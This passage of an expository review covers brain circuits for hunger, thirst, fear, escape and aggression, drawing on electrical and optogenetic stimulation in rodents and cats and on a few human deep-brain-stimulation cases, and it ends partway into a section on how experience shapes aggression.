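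Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski (1970) argued in *Reexamination of the role of the hypothalamus in motivation* that the hypothalamus has much less anatomical specificity than others assumed, and that natural hunger and thirst differ significantly from the states that stimulation produces. Chisholm reports that the position of an electrode within the lateral hypothalamus did not predict what a rat would do. Stimulated rats also preened their tails, shuffled food about or hoarded it. If each of these acts were evidence of a separate drive, there would have to be a drive for preening tails. Valenstein proposed instead that the current brings out "prepotent" responses, those the animal is already most ready to make in its surroundings.

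On this view, stimulation raises a general readiness to act, and the situation determines which act follows. Chisholm objects that the idea is circular, because the only sign that a response is prepotent, meaning the one the animal is most inclined to make, is that the current evokes it. The idea can still be tested, because if the current strengthens whatever the animal is inclined to do, a hungry rat should start to eat. Valenstein and Cox found that hungry rats, which were eating during and between periods of stimulation, were as likely to become drinkers as eaters. Chisholm gave rats practice at drinking while the current was on, and that didn't determine which behaviour appeared first either.

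General readiness also doesn't easily explain the behaviour of Miller's thirsty rats. They were at a drinking tube, so a general increase in readiness should have made them drink more, but they left to look for food. Panksepp's rats worked to stop stimulation at one site and to get it at another, which is hard to explain if both sites produce the same state of readiness.

Learning may explain part of what Valenstein saw. Rats that did not respond at first spent at least two nights in the chamber, receiving 30 seconds of current every five minutes for 12 hours. Rats are active at night, so they may have learned to associate the current with whatever they were doing when it came on. Rats with longer experience of the first object were also slower to switch to another. In experiments on cats and rats, however, attack appeared within the first few trials, before the animals had much chance to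 learn about the current.

A third possibility is that one electrode excites circuits for several specific drives at once. This is plausible because Olds found that sites where hunger affected pressing lay very close to sites where it did not, and that a stronger current could reach from one to the other. Removing the water would then leave the rat with an urge to eat that the current had been producing all along. But a hungry rat should then favour eating from the start, and the deprivation experiment found no such preference. Electrodes are probably too coarse to settle the question for the lateral hypothalamus. The objection is much weaker against the results on defence and attack, where the site of stimulation made a clear difference.

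### Panic, shame and despair in patients

People can report what stimulation feels like, but the evidence comes from small numbers of patients with serious illnesses. Some were being treated with deep brain stimulation, in which a generator under the skin sends rapid pulses to permanently implanted electrodes. The effects of these pulses are even harder to interpret than those of brief currents in animals. Doctors first thought the pulses acted like a lesion, but according to *Chronic Deep Brain Stimulation of the Hypothalamic Nucleus in Wistar Rats*, animal experiments show that they excite nerve fibres while inhibiting neurons. A patient's reaction could come from either effect, or from a region the fibres reach.

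Stimulating the PAG in people produces feelings that match fairly well the behaviour it produces in animals. Del-Ben and Graeff (2009), in *Panic Disorder*, report that awake neurosurgical patients described terror, a sense of impending death and a desire to flee. Their hearts pounded, and they either stopped breathing or breathed too fast. Such reports are rare in recent work. The main exception is a study by Green and colleagues of patients with electrodes in the PAG to control neuropathic pain (pain from nerve damage). Two patients whose electrodes lay towards the top of the PAG reported anxiety, nausea and sweating.

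Panic can also follow stimulation of the hypothalamus. *Human threat circuits* cites three reports of intense anxiety, shortness of breath and raised blood pressure in patients with severe depression, chronic cluster headaches or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

*Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus* (Parvizi, Veit and colleagues, 2022) describes one patient with epilepsy who had 170 electrodes in the brain. Current near the ventromedial hypothalamus, a region where stimulation makes animals attack, caused profound shame, sadness and fear, but no anger. The effect varied with the strength of the current, and the researchers used sham stimulation to check that the patient was not just responding to expectation. Single pulses at the site also evoked activity in the amygdala and several parts of the cortex, so the hypothalamus may have started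 the feeling but not been enough to produce shame by itself. The contrast with animals is less sharp than it looks, because an animal that attacks in defence may also be afraid.

The result can vary greatly between patients. *A high-resolution in vivo magnetic resonance imaging atlas* describes another patient, a 77-year-old with Alzheimer's disease whose doctors stimulated the fornix, a fibre tract that runs through the hypothalamus. The patient recalled memories, more vividly at higher voltages, and the patient's heart rate rose from 58 to 74 beats a minute. The researchers calculated that the current had also spread to the ventromedial hypothalamus, but they did not mention any shame or fear.

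*Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation* (Bejjani, Damier and colleagues, 1999) describes a 65-year-old woman with no history of depression. She was one of 20 patients with Parkinson's disease treated by stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a forebrain structure just above the midbrain. She had an electrode whose lowest contact lay in the left substantia nigra, part of the midbrain, 2 millimetres below the site that relieved her symptoms. Within five seconds of current through that contact, her face showed deep sadness. She began to cry, said she felt worthless and told the doctors, "I don't want to live any more". The despair was gone less than 90 seconds after they switched off the current, and for the next few minutes she laughed and joked with the examiner.

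The doctors repeated the test on two later days without telling her when the current was real. Real stimulation brought the despair back and sham stimulation did nothing. The current left her Parkinson's symptoms unchanged, so they did not explain the despair. For a few minutes at a time, current in the midbrain could take away a person's explicit wish to go on living. She also said that she was "scared in this world", so a person can evidently lose the wish to live and still feel defensive emotions such as fear.

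Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, cite this case and Parvizi's patient to support their view that the midbrain and hypothalamus contain the brain's innate drives. The woman's doctors were more cautious. They suspected that the current had excited or blocked fibres entering, leaving or passing through the substantia nigra, perhaps including those that lead through the thalamus to the frontal cortex. None of the other 19 patients became depressed, and neither did she when the doctors stimulated the right side of her brain. A later scan showed more blood flow in her left orbitofrontal cortex and amygdala during stimulation.

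## Cell-level experiments on danger, hunger and thirst

Optogenetics can target one type of neuron without also affecting its neighbours, as stimulation through an electrode does. Researchers use a virus or a genetically altered mouse to put a light-sensitive protein into that type of neuron, then deliver light through a thin optical fibre. Some of these proteins make the cells fire and others silence them, so researchers can switch off one cell type for a few seconds, just as a threat appears, without destroying the cells. Chemogenetics uses an artificial receptor that responds to a drug, and it works more slowly.

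Researchers use calcium imaging to watch cells without controlling them. A protein glows when a neuron fires, and a miniature microscope on the animal's head records the glow. Arruda Da Costa E. Silva, McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease*, explain that the same cells are easier to follow from day to day with imaging than with electrodes, but imaging blurs the timing of individual impulses. In optogenetics, the light usually reaches many cells at once and makes them fire together, which they may never do naturally.

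### From a shadow to flight

These methods have been especially informative about a mouse's flight from an expanding shadow. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* describes the shortest route through the brain, in which cells in the eye connect directly to the superior colliculus, whose cells connect directly to the PAG. A mouse that has noticed a shadow does not always run, so its flight does not seem to be a simple reflex, even though the route is short.

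In 2018 a team led by the neuroscientist Tiago Branco worked out how the connection between the colliculus and the PAG helps determine whether a mouse flees. *Fright and flight* (2018), from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre in London, where Branco works, describes the mechanism as a threshold. The team showed mice expanding dark spots of different contrast. The more a spot stood out, the more likely the mice were to flee and the faster they ran. Excitatory cells in the colliculus became more active as the threat grew stronger, whereas those in the dorsal (upper) PAG became active when the mouse fled.

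The connection from the colliculus to the PAG is weak and fails most of the time. A faint shadow produces too little activity in the colliculus to activate the PAG. A strong shadow produces a sustained burst, because cells in the colliculus excite one another, and enough of that activity gets through to activate the PAG. To test this, the team blocked the connection chemically but left the colliculus cells able to fire. This stopped three mice from fleeing shadows. In other mice, the team triggered escape by stimulating the colliculus with light. When they blocked the connection, even doubling the intensity of the light did not restore escape.

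Silencing the colliculus mostly stopped mice from responding to the shadow, while silencing the dorsal PAG made them freeze instead of flee. Mice can evidently still recognise the threat without a working dorsal PAG, so these cells trigger flight but do not detect the danger.

Inhibitory cells in the dorsal PAG adjust the threshold for escape. Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*, found that these cells fire steadily even without input from other neurons, and so continuously inhibit the escape cells. When the researchers activated the inhibitory cells as a shadow appeared, the probability of escape fell from 0.88 to 0.13. Silencing the cells during a faint shadow raised it from 0.28 to 0.78. If the researchers activated the cells after a mouse had started running, it often stopped short of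 the shelter, and if they silenced the cells, it often ran too far. Neither change affected how fast the mice moved while exploring, which makes a general effect on movement unlikely.

More recent recordings complicate the 2018 account slightly. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Primed to fire* (2026) reports that the escape cells need thousands of times less input to fire than cells in other parts of the brain. Some fired in response to a threat whether or not the mouse fled, but the two outcomes differed in how many cells fired. The response was the same for threatening sounds and shadows, so by this stage the brain seems to have discarded information about the type of threat.

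The forebrain also influences the decision. The ventral lateral geniculate nucleus, part of the thalamus, sends inhibitory signals to the colliculus. In *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, suppressing the nucleus's inhibitory cells raised the probability of escaping a faint shadow from 37% to 82%. The amygdala seems to matter less for the decision. When Branco's team silenced it in four mice, the animals fled about as often as before but less vigorously. Four mice are too few to rule out a modest effect on the decision. Still, a mouse can apparently flee without the routes from the colliculus to the amygdala. Of the drives in this section, escape from a shadow comes closest to being a product of the brainstem.

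Inherited differences can also affect the threshold. *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice* (Baier, Reinhard and colleagues, 2025) compared two closely related species of deer mouse, one from dense vegetation and one from open fields, all raised in the laboratory. When shown a shadow of intermediate contrast, 24 of 25 dense-vegetation mice fled, compared with only 6 of 28 open-field mice, most of which froze. The colliculus responded similarly in both species. Stimulating the dorsal PAG made the dense-vegetation mice speed up but had no such effect on the open-field mice. Partly silencing the dorsal PAG in the dense-vegetation mice delayed their escape to match that of the open-field mice.

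This is good evidence that evolution can change a drive by altering how a midbrain structure responds. It also shows that findings from one kind of mouse may not hold for another. At full contrast, most of the open-field mice did flee, but activity in their dorsal PAG was only weakly related to their running, so something else may control flight in that species.

### Predators and the hypothalamus

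The hypothalamus plays a larger part in responses to a live predator than in responses to a simple cue such as a shadow. A predator also has a smell and moves unpredictably, and a mouse may need to inspect it before deciding what to do. *The anterior hypothalamic area* (Coletta and Laing, 2026) reviews a route from the ventromedial hypothalamus through the anterior hypothalamic area to the PAG. Using light to activate the fibres between the first two regions makes mice jump and try to escape. It also briefly suppresses drinking.

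The anterior area signals danger and also seems to help select a defence that suits the situation. Its cells become more active when a predator is close. About 90% of them are inhibitory, and stimulating these makes a mouse sniff more, whereas stimulating the excitatory minority makes it run and jump. The inhibitory cells' fibres to the PAG reduce freezing and cautious investigation, while their fibres to the lateral septum, another forebrain region, increase investigation and avoidance.

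Mice need cells in the dorsal premammillary nucleus, also in the hypothalamus, to start fleeing from innate threats. These cells also act through the PAG. Stempel and colleagues list both colliculi and several hypothalamic nuclei among the sources of threat signals to the dorsal PAG, so sights, sounds and predators can all trigger flight through it. Cells in the anterior hypothalamic area can also respond to learned threats. After a tone has been paired with a shock, they respond to the tone alone, though less strongly than to the shock.

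### Signals from the PAG to the amygdala

The PAG both receives signals from the forebrain and sends signals to it. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Periaqueductal gray activates antipredatory neural responses in the amygdala of foraging rats*, studied hungry rats that left a nest to fetch food while a robot predator surged towards them. Of 94 cells they recorded in the dorsal PAG, 22 fired specifically as the robot approached. The researchers then used light to stimulate the dorsal PAG in nine rats without the robot present. These rats abandoned the food and ran back to the nest. Four control rats, whose cells lacked the light-sensitive protein, kept foraging.

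In another group of rats, the researchers stimulated the PAG while recording from 320 cells in the basolateral amygdala, and 34 of these cells fired more. When three of the rats later met the robot, the cells that had responded to PAG stimulation also responded more strongly to the robot than the other cells did. No direct fibres link the two regions, so the signal probably passes through the thalamus.

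The upward signal may help the forebrain learn what to fear. Stimulating the dorsal PAG can replace the foot shock when rats learn to fear a tone. The signal may also contribute to the panic that patients report when surgeons stimulate the PAG.

Kim and colleagues also cite their own earlier experiment, in which electrical stimulation of the PAG made foraging rats flee only if the amygdala was intact, whereas stimulation of the amygdala made them flee even when the PAG was damaged. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Fernandez de Molina and Hunsperger, who found the opposite order of dependence for rage in cats, and with Branco's mice, which still fled with the amygdala silenced. The task may explain part of the difference, because the rats were on their way to food and the amygdala may matter more when an animal has to choose between fleeing and eating. The recordings do not test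 this explanation, since cells that fire during PAG stimulation may not be causing the flight.

### Repeated false alarms

Innate responses to a threat change when it repeatedly proves harmless. In *Interpeduncular GABAergic neuron function controls threat processing and innate defensive adaptive learning*, Williams, Snively and colleagues (2025) exposed 31 mice to overhead shadows several times a day for three days. Over that time the mice froze less, spent less time hiding in the nest and learned to resume exploring sooner. They still reached the nest about as quickly as before.

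The change developed from one day to the next rather than within a single session, as expected if the mice needed time to consolidate what they had learned. Inhibitory cells in the interpeduncular nucleus, in the midbrain, also responded more weakly as the change developed. Silencing those cells while the shadows appeared reduced defensive behaviour, so the cells probably help cause that behaviour.

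Under other conditions, mice learn to suppress the escape itself. *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* suggests that this may happen because reduced activity in the colliculus keeps the signal below the PAG's threshold. Repetition can also make mice more cautious. After Branco's team repeatedly showed seven mice high-contrast shadows in one part of an arena, the share of time the mice spent there fell from 35% to 5%, even though the shadows had never hurt them.

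### Cells for hunger, thirst and nausea

The best-known hunger cells are AgRP neurons, which lie in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus and are named after the agouti-related protein they make. Hormones that reflect the body's energy stores regulate these neurons, and fasting strongly increases their activity. According to *From Reductionism Toward Integration*, well-fed mice ate as if starved when researchers stimulated the neurons, and adult mice stopped eating and died when a toxin destroyed the neurons. But destroying the arcuate nucleus soon after birth does not disrupt feeding, probably because a very young brain can compensate.

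The AgRP experiments also bear on Valenstein's idea that stimulating the hypothalamus creates a general readiness to act, which the surroundings then direct. In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019) tested groups of 16 male mice, placing each male with a receptive female for 20 minutes, with or without food. When food was present, hungrier mice spent less time mating, and well-fed mice with stimulated AgRP neurons spent the least. Without food, the fed, fasted and stimulated mice spent similar amounts of time mating.

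The surroundings clearly mattered, as Valenstein said, but AgRP activity specifically favours eating. Even with no food to distract them, the stimulated mice did not mate more, which they should have done if the activity merely strengthened whatever a male was inclined to do.

AgRP neurons could make a mouse eat by producing an unpleasant state that food relieves. *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?* reports that stimulating these cells is aversive when no food is available. Mice learn to avoid a place where researchers have switched the cells on, and hungry mice learn to prefer a flavour they tasted while the cells were silenced. These findings revive part of the older theory that animals eat to escape discomfort.

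However, AgRP neurons normally fall silent when food appears, before the mouse has eaten enough to meet its needs. If mice ate only to quiet these neurons, they should stop almost at once. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* argues for a lasting effect that makes feeding rewarding. Consistent with this, when Burnett and colleagues stimulated the cells for 20 minutes and stopped before offering food, well-fed female mice in their home cages still ate more than usual. Both accounts may be partly right. An unpleasant signal could push a mouse to search for food, and its after-effects could make the food attractive once the mouse finds it.

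Thirst has dedicated cells in the subfornical organ and the nearby median preoptic nucleus, both in the forebrain. The subfornical organ lacks the usual barrier between blood and brain, so its cells can monitor the blood's saltiness. When researchers switched on its excitatory cells, mice that had already drunk their fill began to drink again within seconds. Mice will also press a lever to turn off artificial activity in the thirst cells of the median preoptic nucleus. The location of these cells in the forebrain may explain why concentrated salt did not make decerebrate rats drink more.

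Some cells important for nausea lie in the area postrema, a part of the medulla that also lacks the blood-brain barrier and can respond to toxins in the blood. Mice cannot vomit, so researchers infer nausea from whether the mice later avoid a flavour. Stimulating certain excitatory cells in the area postrema while a mouse tastes something new makes it avoid that taste afterwards. The signal can therefore start in the lowest part of the brainstem. Using the signal to guide later choices seems to require the forebrain, because decerebrate rats kept swallowing a solution whose taste had repeatedly preceded illness.

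### Hunger against danger

A hungry animal that detects a threat has to prioritize either food or safety. Miralpeix, Eraso-Pichot and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic POMC Neurons Gate the Fear-Feeding Trade-Off*, paired three tones with foot shocks in one group of mice but not in another, with 19 or 20 mice per group. After 24 hours without food, each mouse entered an unfamiliar box containing a food pellet. Both groups took about the same time to take a first bite. The tone started at each mouse's first bite and continued throughout the seven-minute test.

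Mice that had learned to fear the tone took longer to start eating again and ate less overall. Danger took priority only briefly, since most of the difference in eating arose in the first two minutes and the extra freezing lasted only about three. Hunger may have overcome the fear, or the fear may have faded by itself because the tone no longer brought a shock. A well-fed group would have helped to separate these explanations, but every mouse in the experiment had fasted.

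In the same experiment, POMC neurons also affected the balance. These neurons lie in the arcuate nucleus, like the AgRP neurons, and normally reduce eating. They were more active in the frightened mice. When the researchers silenced them, in a test with five mice per group, the mice returned to the food sooner and froze less. Silencing did not shorten the time to the first bite before the tone, which suggests that it had not simply made the mice hungrier. But after a day without food, the mice may already have been eating as soon as they could, so this measure could have missed an increase in hunger.

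The threat in that experiment was learned. *A hypothalamic-thalamostriatal circuit that controls approach-avoidance conflict in rats* describes a conflict between food and the smell of a cat, which rats fear innately. Certain cells in the thalamus responded to the smell. The rats needed these cells to hold back from seeking food, but only when the smell and the chance of food came together, so the cells seem to be involved specifically in resolving the conflict.

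Hunger can also make an animal bolder. In *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects*, mice showed less anxiety in standard tests after 24 hours without food, but not after 12. Activating AgRP neurons reduced anxiety in fed mice, and silencing them weakened the effect of fasting. Branco's laboratory suspects that hunger may also shift the PAG's threshold for escape, but has not yet shown this.

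Danger can also suppress the response to pain. Winke, Aby and colleagues (2026), in *Midbrain somatostatin-expressing cells control pain-suppression during defensive states*, put male mice on a plate that slowly grew hotter. A tone the mice had learned to fear made them wait longer before they licked a paw or jumped. Activating a group of mainly inhibitory cells in the lower PAG eliminated this delay. Silencing the cells made mice slower to react to the heat even when they heard a harmless tone. Avoiding pain normally protects an animal, but a mouse that stops to lick its paw may not escape a predator.

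### Self-preservation without a general survival signal

The cell-level evidence fits the view that self-preservation is several separate drives. The experiments also found cells that help to settle conflicts between these drives, but none that respond to the risk of death as such. Adult mice that lost their AgRP neurons starved, and no general drive to stay alive made them eat. This evidence against a general drive would be weaker if the toxin had also made the mice too ill to eat, but it fits the other findings.

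Almost all of these experiments used laboratory mice, with a few in rats. Several used only males, which is a limitation because results can differ by sex even within one strain. Miralpeix and colleagues found that removing a cannabinoid receptor from POMC neurons changed how male mice balanced fear and feeding, but apparently not how females did. Humans also have a hypothalamus and a PAG, but *The human hypothalamus coordinates switching between different survival actions* describes evidence about the human hypothalamus's role in survival behaviour as very rare.

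## Cell-level experiments on aggression

Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus can make an animal attack, but electrodes could not show which cells were responsible or whether those cells matter in an ordinary fight. In *Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, Lin, Boyle and colleagues (2011) investigated both questions in male mice, concentrating on the VMHvl, the ventrolateral (lower outer) part of the ventromedial hypothalamus. They had stimulated this area extensively with electrodes but never provoked an attack.

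### The cells that start a fight

The researchers used a virus to make VMHvl cells on one side of the brain sensitive to light. The virus does not enter cells through their fibres, so the light could activate only cells whose bodies lay in that spot. The researchers then placed an intruder in the male's home cage, the standard test of aggression in mice. The intruders were females and castrated males, which male mice rarely attack. When the light came on, 11 of 16 males attacked within about five seconds, and 9 of those 11 did so again in a second session up to six days later.

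Light had no obvious effect on four mice in which the virus had reached few cells, or on four that had received saline instead. The effect also depended on where the infected cells were. When the researchers deliberately infected regions next to the VMHvl, light triggered attacks in the three mice in which the virus had spread into the VMHvl, but never in the five in which it had not. Light caused freezing and flight in mice with at least as many infected cells in the upper and central parts of the ventromedial hypothalamus as in the VMHvl. An electrode in the ventromedial hypothalamus could easily excite both groups of cells at once, which may be one reason why electrical stimulation had failed to make mice fight.

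To test whether natural fighting depends on these cells, the team used a virus to give VMHvl cells in 33 other mice a worm channel that stops the cells from firing when the mouse receives the drug ivermectin. After the drug, these mice took longer to attack than control mice and spent less time fighting, and a quarter did not attack at all. They balanced on a rotating rod as well as before and mounted females as usual. Eight days later their aggression had recovered, and a second dose reduced it again. The effect was incomplete, probably because the virus missed some cells. Mice fought less when the virus had reached more cells in the rear half of the VMHvl.

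The VMHvl contains several types of cell. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2014) found in *Scalable Control of Mounting and Attack by ESR1+ Neurons* that activating cells with the oestrogen receptor ESR1 started attacks, whereas activating cells without it did not. Activating the ESR1 cells with weaker light made males mount the other mouse instead. According to Caltech, where both teams worked, the researchers could switch a single animal from mounting to attack by gradually increasing the stimulation, and inhibiting the cells stopped either behaviour abruptly.

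Caltech described the mounting as mating behaviour, which would mean that activity in one set of cells selects between sex and violence. But males also mount other males to assert dominance, and *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state* (Nair, Karigo and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same laboratory, treats this as a mild form of aggression. If the mounting was a show of dominance, stronger light just makes the male more aggressive.

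Mating makes attacks harder to trigger. Light made males attack females in more than 80% of Lin's trials before mounting, but the same light often failed during intercourse. Light four times as intense worked in five of seven males, though more slowly. After ejaculation, the males were as easy to provoke as they had been before mounting.

### Attack as an act and as a motive

When light activated VMHvl cells in Lin's mice, those that were alone did little, apart from sometimes exploring more. The mice needed a target to attack, which suggests that the cells don't simply trigger biting. They attacked much more readily when the target moved. Two of eight mice attacked an inflated glove when it lay still, and six attacked it when the researchers moved it. Six of ten males attacked an anaesthetised mouse when it lay still, and all ten attacked it when the researchers moved it.

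These results suggest that the cells make a mouse ready to attack, but they do not show that it wants to. Falkner, Grosenick and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Hypothalamic control of male aggression-seeking behavior* by letting male mice start fights themselves. A mouse could poke its nose into either of two holes. Poking one did nothing, while poking the other brought in a submissive male a few seconds later. This male had lost many fights, and the mouse could attack him for five to ten seconds. Neither hole gave food or water. Of 76 males, 43 learned to prefer the hole that brought an opponent, and by the last day of training these 43 attacked on about 97% of trials.

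The males poked less when a perforated barrier kept them from attacking, so company alone does not explain the poking. They also poked less when the opponent had not previously been defeated. They seem to have been working for a fight they could win. The 33 males that never learned the task readily learned a similar one for water, so slow learning alone does not explain their failure.

In six trained male mice, silencing the VMHvl reduced poking for an opponent but did not reduce poking for water after retraining. This result is ambiguous because a silenced mouse also fights less when the opponent arrives, so a poke may no longer bring much reward. Stimulation gave clearer evidence. When the researchers switched on a weak light between trials and turned it off as soon as the mouse poked, the mice poked sooner than on trials with sham stimulation, and then bit more often even though the light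 was off. In a separate test, in which each opponent required more pokes than the last, stimulated mice poked for longer before giving up.

The stimulation seemed neither pleasant nor unpleasant. When eight mice could choose between a chamber where the light came on and one where it did not, they showed no consistent preference. By contrast, rats in Panksepp's experiments worked to turn off the current that produced affective attack, and mice avoid places where their hunger cells are stimulated. With only eight mice, the experiment could have missed a weak preference.

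The recordings also fit the idea that VMHvl cells motivate aggression better than the idea that they command attacks. Of 104 VMHvl cells that Lin's team recorded, 43 fired more in the presence of a male intruder, but only five of those fired exclusively during attack. Falkner's team recorded 169 cells in three trained mice. Twenty-four fired more around the moment of the poke, before the opponent arrived, and 19 of those also fired more once he was there. In five other mice, total VMHvl activity began to rise before the poke only as the animals learned that poking brought an opponent, and this rise shrank when it no longer did.

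*Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* (Hashikawa, Hashikawa and colleagues, 2017) compares this sustained activity with that of hunger and thirst cells. Hunger and thirst cells respond to a shortage inside the body, whereas VMHvl cells become active mainly when a rival or something associated with fighting appears. Before an intruder enters, most VMHvl cells fire only about once a second. This supports Hillman's doubts about a constant urge to fight that the rest of the brain must suppress. Mice can still learn to anticipate a fight. When a male met an intruder at the same hour every day, his heart rate and body temperature began to rise beforehand.

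### Line attractors

A motive should outlast the event that triggered it. A mouse that has just faced an intruder attacks the next one sooner, and VMHvl activity can stay high for minutes after an intruder leaves. Single brain cells usually respond much more briefly, so some mechanism must sustain the activity.

Nair and colleagues looked for it in recordings of ESR1 cells from six mice during social encounters. They fitted a mathematical model that summarised the activity of all the recorded cells as seven or eight shared patterns, and estimated how quickly each pattern faded once its input stopped. The usual measure is the time constant, the time a signal takes to fall to about 37% of its starting level. One pattern had an estimated time constant of more than 100 seconds, far longer than the others. Because this pattern fades so slowly, successive inputs add up.

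The level of this slow pattern rose as the encounter escalated. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.30 while the mouse sniffed the intruder, 0.66 during dominance mounting and 0.82 during attack. It stayed high between attacks. A single attack lasted about five seconds, but the brain state in which attacks were likely lasted about 80 seconds. Only around a fifth of the cells contributed strongly to the pattern, and few of those behaved like switches for a particular act.

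This arrangement is called a line attractor. It behaves like a ball in a long trough with a nearly level floor. A push along the trough moves the ball to a new position, where it more or less stays, but if the ball is pushed up the side, it rolls back down. The ball's position along the trough corresponds to how aroused the mouse is. The hypothalamus is like a trough whose floor slopes very slightly, so arousal fades over tens of seconds when nothing renews it.

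Nair and colleagues scored each mouse by comparing its slowest pattern with its second slowest. All six scored above zero, but this means little by itself because the score cannot be negative. The finding that mice with a slower pattern were also more aggressive is more persuasive. The researchers found no line attractor in the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus that drives male mating. Many cells there fired briefly during a particular act, such as mounting. The hypothalamus evidently does not handle all social drives the same way.

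Recordings cannot show whether the cells sustain this activity themselves, because an intruder keeps giving off smells and another region might be supplying a steady input. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. They first found that the same slow pattern appears when a mouse only watches other mice fight, which let them hold its head still under a microscope and activate chosen individual cells with finely focused light.

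When the researchers activated cells that belonged to the attractor, the effects of successive pulses added up and the activity persisted after the light went off. Activating cells outside it had only a brief effect, and the network quickly returned to roughly its earlier state. Both results match how a ball in a trough should behave. Attractor cells also tended to excite one another, which would help keep them active. Another 2024 paper listed by the David Anderson Lab reports that the attractor requires neuropeptides, chemical messengers that typically act more slowly than ordinary neurotransmitters.

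The perturbations are strong evidence that the hypothalamus can hold a level of arousal, but weaker evidence that this level causes fighting, since a mouse with its head clamped cannot attack. Lee's experiment partly addresses this limitation, because stronger stimulation of the ESR1 cells made freely behaving mice progress through the same sequence of acts that accompanies the natural rise in activity. Line attractors also occur outside aggression. Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, found one in the female VMHvl that tracks sexual receptivity and appears and disappears with the oestrus cycle.

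### From the hypothalamus to the PAG

A pathway from the hypothalamus to the midbrain appears to help turn aggressive arousal into biting. In *Hierarchical Representations of Aggression in a Hypothalamic-Midbrain Circuit* (2020), Falkner, Lin and their colleagues traced excitatory fibres from the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus (VMHvl) to the lateral periaqueductal grey. Cells there were more selective for attack than those in the VMHvl, and many fired in time with the jaw muscles during bites.

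Li and colleagues identified another group of attack cells in the upper middle part of the PAG. These cells make a signalling molecule encoded by the gene *Tac2*. Their activity rose sharply at the start of each attack and fell when it ended. It did not change significantly when the mouse sniffed the intruder or rattled its tail, and fox odour and painful heat had no clear effect either. Other cells in the same area also responded to attacks, but only about a third as strongly.

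Li's team then destroyed about 80% of the Tac2 cells in aggressive males, which fought less afterwards but still investigated intruders normally. Silencing the cells with a drug also reduced fighting. In males that rarely fought, activating the cells tripled the share that attacked, without changing how much the mice moved. Control mice, whose cells carried only a fluorescent marker, did not respond to the drug in this way. Fluoxetine, which raises serotonin levels, blocked the effect of activation when the researchers injected it into this part of the PAG.

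The Tac2 cells are active only briefly, whereas activity in the VMHvl is slow and lasting. The hypothalamus seems to maintain the readiness to fight, while the PAG seems to help turn it into separate attacks. The two PAG studies disagree on the details, however, since Li and colleagues found little sign that fighting activated the lateral PAG. They also did not silence the VMHvl while activating the Tac2 cells. Stimulating a cat's PAG still evokes rage after damage to the hypothalamus, but it is unknown whether the Tac2 cells alone could make a mouse fight a rival or seek one out.

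### Triggers and brakes in the forebrain

Mice recognise rivals largely by smell. Signals from the nose reach the VMHvl through the medial amygdala and a neighbouring forebrain region, partly via the ventral premammillary nucleus, which is also in the hypothalamus. Hashikawa and colleagues report that silencing this nucleus largely eliminates the VMHvl's response to a provoking intruder. VMHvl cells are less active in response to urine from castrated males, which contains fewer of the relevant odours, than to urine from intact males.

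Activating inhibitory cells in the medial amygdala can also make mice attack, according to *Current Views of Hypothalamic Contributions to the Control of Motivated Behaviors*. This is a little odd, since the amygdala cells thought to promote aggression mostly inhibit the VMHvl. They may silence other cells that normally suppress the VMHvl cells that drive attack.

Older experiments suggest that part of the amygdala restrains aggression. According to Hillman, stimulating the corticomedial part, which includes the medial amygdala, reduced activity in the hypothalamus, while stimulating the basolateral part made the hypothalamus more excitable. Cutting the main pathway from the corticomedial part made rodents and cats more aggressive. Both the older and newer results may be right, because an electrode or a cut affects many types of cells and fibres at once.

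The lateral septum restrains aggression. Wong, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Effective modulation of male aggression through lateral septum to medial hypothalamus projection*, found that inhibiting the lateral septum increased aggression, while activating it suppressed attacks already under way. Activating only its fibres to the VMHvl stopped attack but not mounting. It also reduced activity in cells that are normally active during attack and increased it in cells that are normally suppressed during attack.

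The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, can restrain aggression too. Hillman describes experiments in which stimulating parts of it in cats delayed and weakened the rage caused by electrically stimulating the hypothalamus. Cats with damage to one of these parts, the anterior cingulate, raged when handled and attacked other cats. The medial prefrontal cortex also affects social rank, which rose in mice when researchers strengthened certain connections there and fell when they weakened them.

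### Fighting rivals and hunting prey

Hunting also involves pursuit and biting, but it relies on partly different circuits, as Panksepp's work on quiet biting in rats had suggested. Han, Tellez and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated Control of Predatory Hunting by the Central Nucleus of the Amygdala*, made mice attack insects and artificial prey by activating the amygdala's central nucleus. One pathway from there, to the reticular formation in the lower brainstem, controlled biting, and another, to the PAG, controlled pursuit. Damaging either pathway disrupted the behaviour it controlled. *Hypothalamic Circuits for Predation and Evasion* (2018) adds a route from the lateral hypothalamus to the PAG. Activating the inhibitory cells in this route made mice attack prey, whereas activating the excitatory cells made them flee.

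By contrast, light did not make mice attack intruders when Lin's team had infected cells in the lateral hypothalamus. The infection was not limited to one cell type, so this result is only suggestive. The pathways for hunting and fighting both reach the PAG, so it is a poor place to look for a single source of aggression. Whether an animal hunts or fights seems to depend largely on which forebrain cells are active.

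### Hormones, sex, housing and past victories

Researchers usually call aggression innate because a mouse can attack without being taught how. Dayu Lin, who led the 2011 experiments, makes this point in *The multi-phase plasticity supporting winner effect*, a talk summary, but adds that experience changes aggression a great deal.

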